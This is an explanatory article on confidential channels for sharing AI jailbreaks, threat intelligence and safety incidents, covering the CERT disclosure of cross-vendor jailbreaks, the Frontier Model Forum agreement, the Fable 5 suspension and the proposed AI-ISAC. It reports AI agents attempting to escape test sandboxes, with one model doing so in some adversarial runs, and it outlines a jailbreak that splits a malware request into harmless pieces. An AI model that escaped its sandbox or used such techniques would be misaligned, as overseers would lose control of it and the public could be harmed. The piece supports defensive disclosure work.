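# Confidential channels for sharing AI threat intelligence and safety incidents

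## What is a confidential channel, and why not simply publish?

A confidential channel shares findings with named recipients rather than the public, under rules on what the recipients may do with them. In AI, the findings mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the recipients are other AI companies, government bodies or both. Some channels are based on voluntary agreements between companies, and others on laws in California, other US states and the European Union that require developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Computer security, aviation and nuclear power have had comparable arrangements for decades, and people who design channels for AI often draw on them.

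A flaw shared by several companies' products shows why anyone would want a confidential channel. By early March 2025, reports of two jailbreaks, one from David Kuzsmar and one from Jacob Liddle, had reached the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs since 1988. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. The CERT Coordination Center (2025) recorded in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* that the first jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on eight products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. The center told DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April, before telling the public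 on 25 April.

If it had published everything on 6 March, anyone with an account could have typed the same text into eight services and asked for help with drugs, weapons, phishing emails or malware, and none of the companies would have had a day to prepare. Only the companies can do much good with the exact wording, because only they can change the services. Users and officials have reason to want to know that the flaw exists, but they can wait some weeks and do not need the text. Risk analysts call this problem an information hazard, meaning a risk of harm that arises from true information becoming known.

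The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own and saw the greater danger in how many systems they affected. There is also no proof in the record that the private warning led to repairs everywhere. The center wrote that various vendors had altered their services, but its list includes a statement from only one of them, DeepSeek, which called the first finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the model's architecture.

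The list of recipients matters as much as the delay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the best-known channel between AI companies. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A warning that went only to those six would have missed DeepSeek, Mistral and X. Flaws that affect more than one company are common in AI, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting them, and the practices of software security suit them poorly. A software bug usually either lets an intruder in or does not, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it has no clear line between an exploited state and a safe one. As one remedy, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a coordination center that routes each report by tags, so that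 Meta would subscribe to reports about its Llama models and a government agency to those with consequences for cybersecurity.

A person who finds a jailbreak often has nobody to send it to. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Both men test models for a living and are arguing for a new institution, so theirs is an advocate's account. Even so, they agree that posting a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed is unsafe, because criminals could use it.

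### The kinds of finding

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. A jailbreak is one kind, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, exploits another. Vulnerabilities suit a confidential channel well because there is usually something to fix and a time after which secrecy matters less.

Threat intelligence is information that defenders gather about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Companies already publish a good deal of it. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists eight public reports by OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025 on malicious uses of its models, including phishing, malware and influence campaigns. Companies are more likely to withhold details that would show attackers how they were caught.

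A developer can discover a dangerous capability without any attack, for example by testing a model and finding that it can help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also includes evidence of deception, power-seeking and long-term planning in this category. There may be no patch for a capability, and news that a model has it can attract people who want to use it.

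An incident is an event that caused harm, by which Kolt and colleagues meant death or serious injury, damage to critical infrastructure or the environment, or a breach of computer security. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an AI agent trying and failing to leave its test environment. Outsiders seldom hear of near misses. Kolt and colleagues noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that breaches make headlines, but "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". He thought near misses would be the most valuable information for companies to share.

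### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguished between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people use interchangeably.

Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It usually happens before any particular event, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. It runs one way, and the law usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an event and recovering from it, often under pressure and with incomplete information. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it, with outside investigators or agencies when needed.

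| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an event, within a set period | Immediately, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all parties | Usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight, and awareness of what is going wrong | Containment and repair |
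| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

The same event can call for all three. If an agent broke into another firm's servers, the developer would first have to stop the agent and warn the victim, then perhaps notify a regulator, and later tell its competitors how the agent got out so they could check their own systems. Each recipient needs a different message. The victim needs network addresses and the times of the break-in within hours, while competitors can use a technical account weeks later.

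Rules go wrong when they use a message meant for one purpose to serve another. The Forum's main worry is that a sharing scheme could accidentally trigger a duty to report. If a company expects that warning a competitor will start a regulator's deadline or create evidence against itself, it will share less, and it will leave out the early, uncertain signals that sharing is meant to pass on.

Reporting duties that cover too many minor incidents can also make serious ones harder to find. In September 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* reported that tens of thousands of problematic actions by frontier models were under investigation, most of them without known harm outside the laboratory. The article relayed an Axios story that rested partly on unnamed sources. It also cited Anthropic's finding that its model Opus 5.5 tried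 to escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of adversarial tests. At that rate, 100,000 similar runs would produce 1,500 attempts. If the law required a formal notice for each, officials would have to search through all of them for the serious cases. Without any notices, they might never learn that attempts were becoming more frequent. The Forum would leave such events to voluntary sharing and require formal reports only for those above a defined threshold.

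It is also a mistake to require the root cause of an incident within a few days. That deadline makes sense for a first notice, but people who must also give the cause by then will guess. Another mistake is to require reports without giving the authority that receives them the staff to act on them.

The Forum has an interest in making these arguments, because reporting laws bind its member companies and narrow definitions suit them. The events of 2026 are a reason to be cautious about leaving too much to these companies' discretion. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (12 November 2026) reported that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterward, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The Forum's distinction still holds, because a legislator can accept it and set a low threshold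 for compulsory reporting.

### How to describe a channel

Six questions are enough to describe any of these channels: who sends, who receives, what triggers a message, what the recipient may do with it, what protects the sender, and what the public eventually learns.

The sender is often a company with information about its own model, though in the CERT case it was an outside researcher. Kolt and colleagues proposed that details of training runs and commercial use go only to government, while evidence of risks, harms and safeguards also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive information only if it contributed some, which rewards joining and keeps out free riders. They acknowledged that the two categories overlap. For example, a new method of training a model to behave safely is both a safeguard that competitors should know about and a commercial asset.

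A trigger may be a set event or a participant's judgment that others ought to know. Either way, the parties need a common measure of seriousness, which they have lacked for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that each company grades submissions by its own, often unpublished, standard. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it would rate a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use, somewhat as the security industry's CVSS scores rate software flaws.

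What a recipient is allowed to do with a finding can matter more than the finding. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, found a way past its safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to officials. ITPro reported that he raised broad concerns about frontier models, but IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) says he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others about the Fable finding itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone.

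The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, countered that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The government lifted the ban after two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also turned away more harmless programming requests. Officials with power over exports could use Amazon's finding to take a product off the market,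 whereas another company could have used it only to check and fix its own safeguards. Members of the Forum may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, and a company deciding whether to brief a government will want to know whether any such limit applies to the government.

A contract may protect the sender, as may a safe harbor, a legal rule that shields people who report or share in good faith from specified penalties or liability. Contracts can also restrict sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks through bounty programs that include nondisclosure agreements. On Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reading, these agreements may prevent a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company from telling a second company whose model has the same flaw.

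The CERT center published a general description after seven weeks. The Forum publishes far less. In its *Progress Update*, it said members had exchanged material ranging from vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to safety protocols, but it gave little detail about any particular flaw.

Several of the channels below are still proposals. SAFE, which an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations announced in August 2026, would take confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses. Gold Eagle already exists. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* described it as a voluntary US government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find.

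| Channel | From and to | What sets off a message | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement of March 2025 | Member companies, to one another | A finding in one of the agreed categories | Voluntary |
| Proposed US information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI | Members and the center, both ways | New threat intelligence | Voluntary |
| Near-miss schemes, such as the proposed SAFE | Organizations that build or run AI, to an independent body | An incident or near miss | Voluntary |
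| Exchange with governments, including Gold Eagle and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developers and agencies, both ways | Model tests, newly found flaws or threats | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 and laws in other states | Frontier developers, to a state authority; in California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | In California, a "critical safety incident" | Required |
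| EU AI Act | Providers, to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities | A "serious incident" | Required |

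## What do AI companies tell one another through the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by six large American AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee that it had by then put more than $10 million into research on AI security and testing. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it has the same tax status as American trade associations. Almost all public knowledge of its work comes from its own statements.

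The founders gave the Forum the task of building "trusted, secure mechanisms" through which companies and governments could share information about AI risks. This took until 2025, and the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what competing firms could tell one another and under what legal protection. Meanwhile, the Forum practiced on material that its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped alert the right researchers at the other companies, which depended more on knowing whom to contact than on secrecy.

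All six members then signed an agreement to share findings, and the Forum announced it on 28 March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, stays among the members and concerns serious risks to national security and public safety. Priority goes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to advanced cyberattacks.

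### What the agreement covers

A finding has to fit one of three categories: vulnerabilities, threats, or capabilities of concern.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning. Members have the most to gain from sharing jailbreaks that work on several companies' products, as Kuzsmar's did. A jailbreak would also have to involve one of the serious risks for the agreement to cover it. One that produces working malware is close to the agreement's purpose, while one that only makes a chatbot swear probably falls outside it.

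The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or to manipulate them. If a company caught an intruder trying to reach the servers that hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could share the intruder's network addresses, and the other members could search their own logs for them. This definition is narrower than threat intelligence in general, because the target is the model itself. A gang that opens an ordinary account and has a model polish its phishing emails is attacking the people who receive the emails. It is unclear from the Forum's wording whether members would share that gang's details, although the OpenAI reports that the Forum used in its early briefings dealt with this kind of misuse.

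Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with a biological weapon, skill in cyberattacks, or the ability to act for a long time without human direction. A recent example is Anthropic's Mythos, which Meserole described as the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic published that result, but a private message could add how the testers got the model to perform so well. Competitors could then check whether their own models had the same ability without anyone having noticed.

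The Frontier Model Forum says it keeps the scope narrow so that it can connect the people at each company who are building the defenses and give them only what they need for that work. As a result, many harms, such as fraud or fake intimate images, need some other channel unless they involve one of the listed risks.

### What a recipient may do with a finding

Members may use what they receive in nine ways, and the Forum ties all of them to safety and security.

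| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection, and intelligence about attackers, such as profiles and traces of a break-in |
| Safe development of models | Safer training practices, including synthetic data that closes known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Plans and countermeasures that a company prepares in advance for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Tests for safety and security risks, including red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker |
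| Safeguards | Defenses against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Research that supports responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Systems that notice odd behavior, unauthorized access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and repairing flaws in the company's own systems |

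The Forum has not described any exchange in detail, but its terms are specific enough to illustrate with a hypothetical one. Suppose a tester at Microsoft discovers that a request for malware gets past its model's safeguards if the user splits it into harmless-looking pieces. Microsoft first has to decide whether to tell anyone. It will probably want to fix the model before it does, because a description of the jailbreak would reveal the model's weakness, and five competitors may read it.

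If Microsoft goes ahead, the message might contain the prompts, the model's answers and a note on which fixes worked. OpenAI, as one recipient, could run the prompts against its own models (a vulnerability assessment) and add them to the tests it runs before each release (model evaluation). If the prompts worked, OpenAI could write thousands of variations and train a filter to recognize them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples, so even a short message may be very useful. OpenAI could also search its records for customers who had already used the jailbreak. If it found any, it could share that threat intelligence with Microsoft.

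The Forum has not published a list of forbidden uses, so outsiders have to infer them from what the nine permitted uses leave out. OpenAI could not use Microsoft's message to tell customers that Microsoft's model had failed a test, or train its own model on the malware to make it a better programmer. The nine uses also don't cover giving the jailbreak to a journalist, a client or a government agency.

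Other cases are harder to classify. A jailbroken model's answers can help train a filter, but they can also help train a model to be better at attacking computers. The Forum allows synthetic data for training only where it closes a known safety gap, but the same files would serve either purpose, and Microsoft could not see how OpenAI used them. OpenAI might also repair its model with Microsoft's help, which the rules allow, and then gain sales by advertising it as the safer of the two. People also cannot forget a competitor's weakness when they next plan a product. Because the Forum brings together technical teams, the knowledge may not spread far inside each company, but the Forum has not said publicly whether those teams must keep it from their colleagues in sales and strategy.

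### A finding between two members

Under the published terms, the nine uses restrict companies that receive a finding, but not the company that made it. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, but in the Fable 5 case of June 2026, Amazon had found the way past Fable's safeguards itself, so the nine uses did not stop it from going to the government.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that Thursday and Friday. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. Neither account mentions the Forum, so it is unknown whether Amazon also sent the jailbreak through the members' channel. Anthropic told officials that people could get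 the same results from other models. If that was right, Amazon had good reason to use the channel, because the other members needed to look for the weakness in their own products and a call to the White House would not help them do that.

The people who saw the evidence disagreed about how bad it was. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". The same disagreement arises in a confidential channel whenever the sender thinks a jailbreak is urgent and the recipient thinks it is trivial, and sharing more jailbreaks does not resolve it.

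The companies have therefore been working on a common scale. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company announced that it had started on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework came later and concerns jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that a jailbreak receives four scores from zero to three:

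- capability gain, meaning how much more the jailbroken model offers an attacker than existing tools do
- scope, from a single task to unrelated kinds of attack
- ease of deployment, from expert steering to something a novice could run
- ease of discovery, from a costly search to a technique that anyone can look up

Capability gain matters most because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. The two sides disagreed about it in the Fable case. If other models would have given the same help, as Anthropic maintained, the gain was close to zero and the overall rating would be low, however easy the trick was to use. Officials told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, on which Fable is based. On that premise, the gain would score much higher. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to one score, which an independent tester could have checked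 by sending the same requests to competing models.

Ratings are hard to compare over time because the baseline moves as models and tools improve. The same jailbreak could earn a three in one year and a zero two years later. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

### What the Forum reports, and what outsiders cannot check

The Frontier Model Forum published the first results on 16 February 2026 in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The most concrete is the exchange of jailbreak repositories. A repository is more useful than a single warning because a company can test its filters against the whole collection and see what share of the jailbreaks gets through.

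The members had also used the channel to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate user or a dangerous one might ask. For example, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might both ask how a virus evades the immune system. The resources include documents on how models should answer such questions and accompanying sets of test questions. Joint work makes sense here because if one company's model refuses a question and another's answers it, a malicious user can switch models, and the more careful company loses legitimate researchers to its competitor. Members can narrow these differences by roughly agreeing on which questions models should answer.

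In May the Forum went a little further and wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example. A single anonymized case, such as one member blocking a jailbreak that another had reported days earlier, would have been more informative.

Outsiders cannot test the claim, because the Forum has described the agreement without publishing its text. They do not know how many findings the members have exchanged, whether all six contribute, or whether each message goes to all of them. The word "voluntary" suggests that no member has to share any particular finding, but only the text could show whether signing creates some lesser obligation, such as replying to a warning. The Forum has not mentioned a penalty for a member that misuses what it receives or that receives findings without sharing any.

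Forum members have an incentive to take information without giving any. A company that shares a jailbreak spends staff time and exposes a weakness to its competitors, who get most of the benefit. Kolt and colleagues proposed giving information only to developers who contribute some, but the Forum has not said whether it has such a rule. Members may share some information even without one. There are only six, so the others would probably notice if one stayed silent for a year, and a disaster involving one company's model would lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all. A member might still withhold an embarrassing finding just before a product launch.

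Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want companies to use the channel heavily, have asked for figures on its use. Publishing totals would not help attackers, so the usual argument for secrecy is weak. But totals could mislead, because a member that sent 500 trivial jailbreaks would look more generous than one that sent a single serious one. Meserole urged Congress to focus on the signal in such channels rather than the volume. Better figures to publish would be the median time between a warning and a repair, and the number of cases in which the recipient found the same flaw in its own model.

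### The companies outside

Several important developers do not belong to the Forum, including SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would test voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It repeated the plan in May and added that it would explore sharing with government partners. Meserole calls the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests a contract separate from membership that another company could sign without joining. In late June 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, which collects its statements on the subject, named no new signatory.

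Adding companies is difficult because each new recipient could leak a jailbreak, and a newcomer needs staff who will read the messages. SpaceXAI sent an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported a chemical weapons jailbreak, which raises doubts about whether its staff would read them, although a message from a competitor might get more attention than one from a stranger.

The Chinese companies pose a further problem because most of their models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. A company that runs its model as an online service can add a filter the same afternoon it receives a warning, but a developer cannot force a repair on copies people have already downloaded. DeepSeek or Moonshot could use a warning to fix their own online services and make their next models safer, but the old copies would not change. A warning to them therefore protects fewer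 people, and a leak would do more harm.

Governments differ from other recipients because they can act against the sender. After the Fable ban, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government. Meserole, who testified eight days before the ban, asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency. His general advice to Congress was to strengthen existing channels and avoid creating entirely new ones, as one would expect from the head of an existing channel.

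### Copying models: safety or commerce?

The best-documented use of the Forum since the agreement is detecting adversarial distillation, which concerns the companies' business interests as much as public safety. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum for this purpose, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers do it openly to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model against that company's terms of service.

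Copying a model takes a very large number of questions, and someone who spread them over several companies' services might look like an ordinary heavy customer to each. One company's description of the pattern could help another recognize it. OpenAI confirmed that it took part in the sharing. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the rest of the account depends on unnamed sources.

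The companies have a clear commercial motive. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, and according to one of the unnamed sources, US officials estimated that such copying cost those labs billions of dollars in profit a year. Copied models can be cheaper than the originals, and customers who can download a good model have less reason to pay for a subscription.

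Meserole argued in his testimony that distillation is a safety problem because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. A foreign rival could use it to build up its capabilities quickly, he said, and state-linked hackers could then use those capabilities against the United States. If the rival released the copy openly, criminals could use it too, and no company could stop them. He also said that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

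Part of this argument is persuasive. A developer's filters usually sit around the model, so someone who collects only its answers does not get the filters. Programming skill passes readily from a teacher model to its student and is close to skill at finding security flaws. The argument is weaker for biological and chemical weapons. If the teacher refuses dangerous questions, its answers contain little about them, and the student gains mostly general ability. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The three companies can count suspicious requests, but as of April they had not produced evidence of how much Chinese progress depended on them.

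The agreement does not settle whether it covers distillation, which the Forum's published categories do not mention. Distillation might count as a threat, since the copier's access breaks the terms of service, but a customer who pays for answers and misuses them is very different from an intruder who steals the weights. In several places, the agreement also permits use "for safety and security purposes only", and it does not mention protecting revenue. If OpenAI warned Google about accounts that were harvesting answers on how to exploit software, Google's reasons for blocking them would easily fit the agreement. If the accounts were harvesting polite replies to customer complaints, Google would mainly be protecting its business. The two warnings might look almost identical, and everyone in the channel would have an interest in treating both as safety matters.

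Sharing information about distillation therefore probably protects both safety and commercial interests, with commerce the stronger motive for most of it. That motive does not make the sharing improper, since banks also share information about fraud to save money. But it makes the limits on how companies may use the information less credible, and it is a reason to record distillation warnings separately. Otherwise the Forum could report a large number of warnings when most concerned the copying of models and few concerned weapons. For now the companies share little even about distillation, because they are unsure how much antitrust law allows them to tell one another.

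### Would the planned standards authority share information?

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to launch a second industry body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Later accounts rely largely on that report, which drew on unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that The Next Web had not verified the report.

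The idea goes back at least to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body with US government backing, modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel firms that break its rules. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) contrasts his proposal with the position of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products. A draft White House order on a public-private body then stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead by themselves.

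*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account by 李, has the fullest list of SAFA's intended tasks. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, define what the companies' existing voluntary promises require, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing center.

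None of these tasks is an exchange of jailbreaks or threat intelligence among companies, so the plan would not replace the Forum's channel. The incident rules could still affect it. If SAFA defined what counts as an incident and how serious it is, Forum members could use the same definitions to decide when to warn one another. The effect would also depend on who receives the incident reports, which the published accounts leave out. If developers sent them to SAFA, it would also become a confidential channel, possibly one with power to punish the sender, as FINRA has. Forum members would then have to consider whether a frank message to a competitor through the Forum might become evidence against them at SAFA.

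SAFA's enforcement powers and membership were unsettled in late September. The first companies whose models it assessed would probably not include Meta, which signed the Forum's agreement, or many developers of open models. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new body would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution.

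## What would an AI information sharing and analysis center do, and where does the plan stand?

Only the Frontier Model Forum's six members can use its channel. Hospitals and banks facing attackers who use AI get no warnings through it and cannot use it to report what they have seen. In July 2025 the US government proposed a center that could fill this gap, modeled on the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that many industries already run. Sixteen months later there was no public sign that it had opened.

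### How an ISAC works

American ISACs began with a 1998 presidential directive that asked the private owners of essential services to organize against attacks. The financial industry opened its center, the Financial Services ISAC, in 1999. It is a non-profit whose members include banks, insurers and payment companies. Members pay yearly dues, which rise with a firm's size and help pay for analysts, a secure website and an alert service.

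Suppose a clerk at a mid-sized bank opens a fake invoice that installs malware. The bank's security team recovers a digital fingerprint of the file, the web address the malware contacted and the account that sent the invoice. The bank submits these traces, called indicators, through the secure website and chooses whether to give its name. Analysts at the center check them, because a mistaken alert could lead hundreds of banks to block a legitimate supplier. They compare the indicators with other members' submissions, remove anything that would identify the bank, and send out an alert that explains the attack and how to stop it. Members can also load the indicators into their security systems, which then block the address automatically.

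Hiding the bank's identity takes more than deleting its name. The invoice may address the clerk personally, and a competitor may be able to guess the bank from a detail such as its accounting software. In AI this step would be harder still. Only a few companies make frontier models, so an alert about a jailbreak that works on one model either identifies the product, and therefore the company, or leaves defenders unsure what to protect. The indicators are also less exact, because an attacker can reword a jailbreak endlessly, whereas a file's fingerprint matches every identical copy. An AI center would therefore have to describe methods as well as list traces, and those descriptions do more harm if they leak.

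ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit how far recipients can share information. The protocol is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, and the sender chooses the label.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber, marked "strict" | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
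| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

A working jailbreak would probably be labeled red or amber, while general advice on limiting what an AI assistant can access could be labeled clear. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), an alert from the water industry's center, is labeled clear because it only summarizes a government announcement.

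Unlike the Forum's nine permitted uses, the labels restrict only who sees a finding, not what a recipient may do with it. An AI center with competing developers among its members would need both kinds of rule. Otherwise, a developer could comply with the amber label by keeping a rival's jailbreak within the company, and still give it to the team that plans its next product.

### The record of existing centers

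Nobody has a good measure of how many attacks ISACs prevent. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, claims success for the model, saying that people once considered the centers ineffective and now want to form one whenever they see a gap in sharing. That is evidence of the model's popularity rather than its effectiveness, and it comes from an ISAC. Comparing members' losses with those of similar firms outside would be a fairer test, but it could still mislead because firms that join probably take security more seriously to begin with.

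Free riding, which could weaken the Forum's channel, has long been a concern for ISACs too. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in a 2003 model that firms can keep free riding even when sharing would lower security costs for all of them, unless they get some reward for contributing.

Dues solve part of this problem. A small credit union with two IT staff may never discover a new attack, but its dues help pay the analysts, and protecting firms like it is one reason to have a center. The center is harmed when the few members with the most to share stop sharing. Something like this happened to a related system, the automated feed of threat indicators run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that participation had fallen by more than half between 2020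 and 2022. The number of indicators fell much more steeply, largely because one federal agency had stopped sending them.

An AI center would depend even more on a few contributors. Thousands of utilities and hospitals could read its alerts, but much of the information they need would come from a handful of developers that can see how attackers use their models.

### What the AI Action Plan proposed

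The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called on the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to establish an "AI-ISAC", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The center would share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as power, water, banking and health care. It would be the first ISAC to serve a technology rather than a sector.

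Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information through the center and to brief the government, which could then warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, malware that acts by itself and weaknesses in AI models. For example, suppose several banks receive unusually convincing phishing emails. The banks have the emails, and the developer whose model wrote them has the criminal's account and the instructions typed there. If a center matched the two, the developer could close the account and see which hospitals or insurers the criminal had planned to attack next. The Financial Services ISAC covers the banks' side of this case and the Forum covers the developers' side, but neither was set up to connect them.

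The proposal leaves open who the members would be. A center for AI developers would overlap with the Forum, while one for power companies and hospitals would overlap with the ISACs that many of them already belong to. The center would add the most to existing channels if both groups joined, but then a developer's account of a weakness in its model might go to thousands of organizations, and a developer that feared a leak would share less. The center could address this with two tiers, sending the full technical account to developers under a red label and practical instructions to everyone else under a green one.

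### From a draft memo to silence

Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity work at the time and later became the agency's acting director, gave the fullest public account of progress at an industry conference in Washington on 3 February 2026. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described "a pre-decisional memo" that contained several options and was still moving through the government. He knew of no launch date. The hardest question seemed to be how to divide leadership between government and industry.

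Andersen also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups, and to make the center good enough that companies would not later set up a rival. A private body had already taken the name "AI-ISAC." In October 2025, AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a center in Florida under an association of information sharing groups. The press release promised round-the-clock monitoring and exchange between the public and private sectors, but it named no AI developer as a member. This center is separate from the government's plan, though the shared name makes the two easy to confuse.

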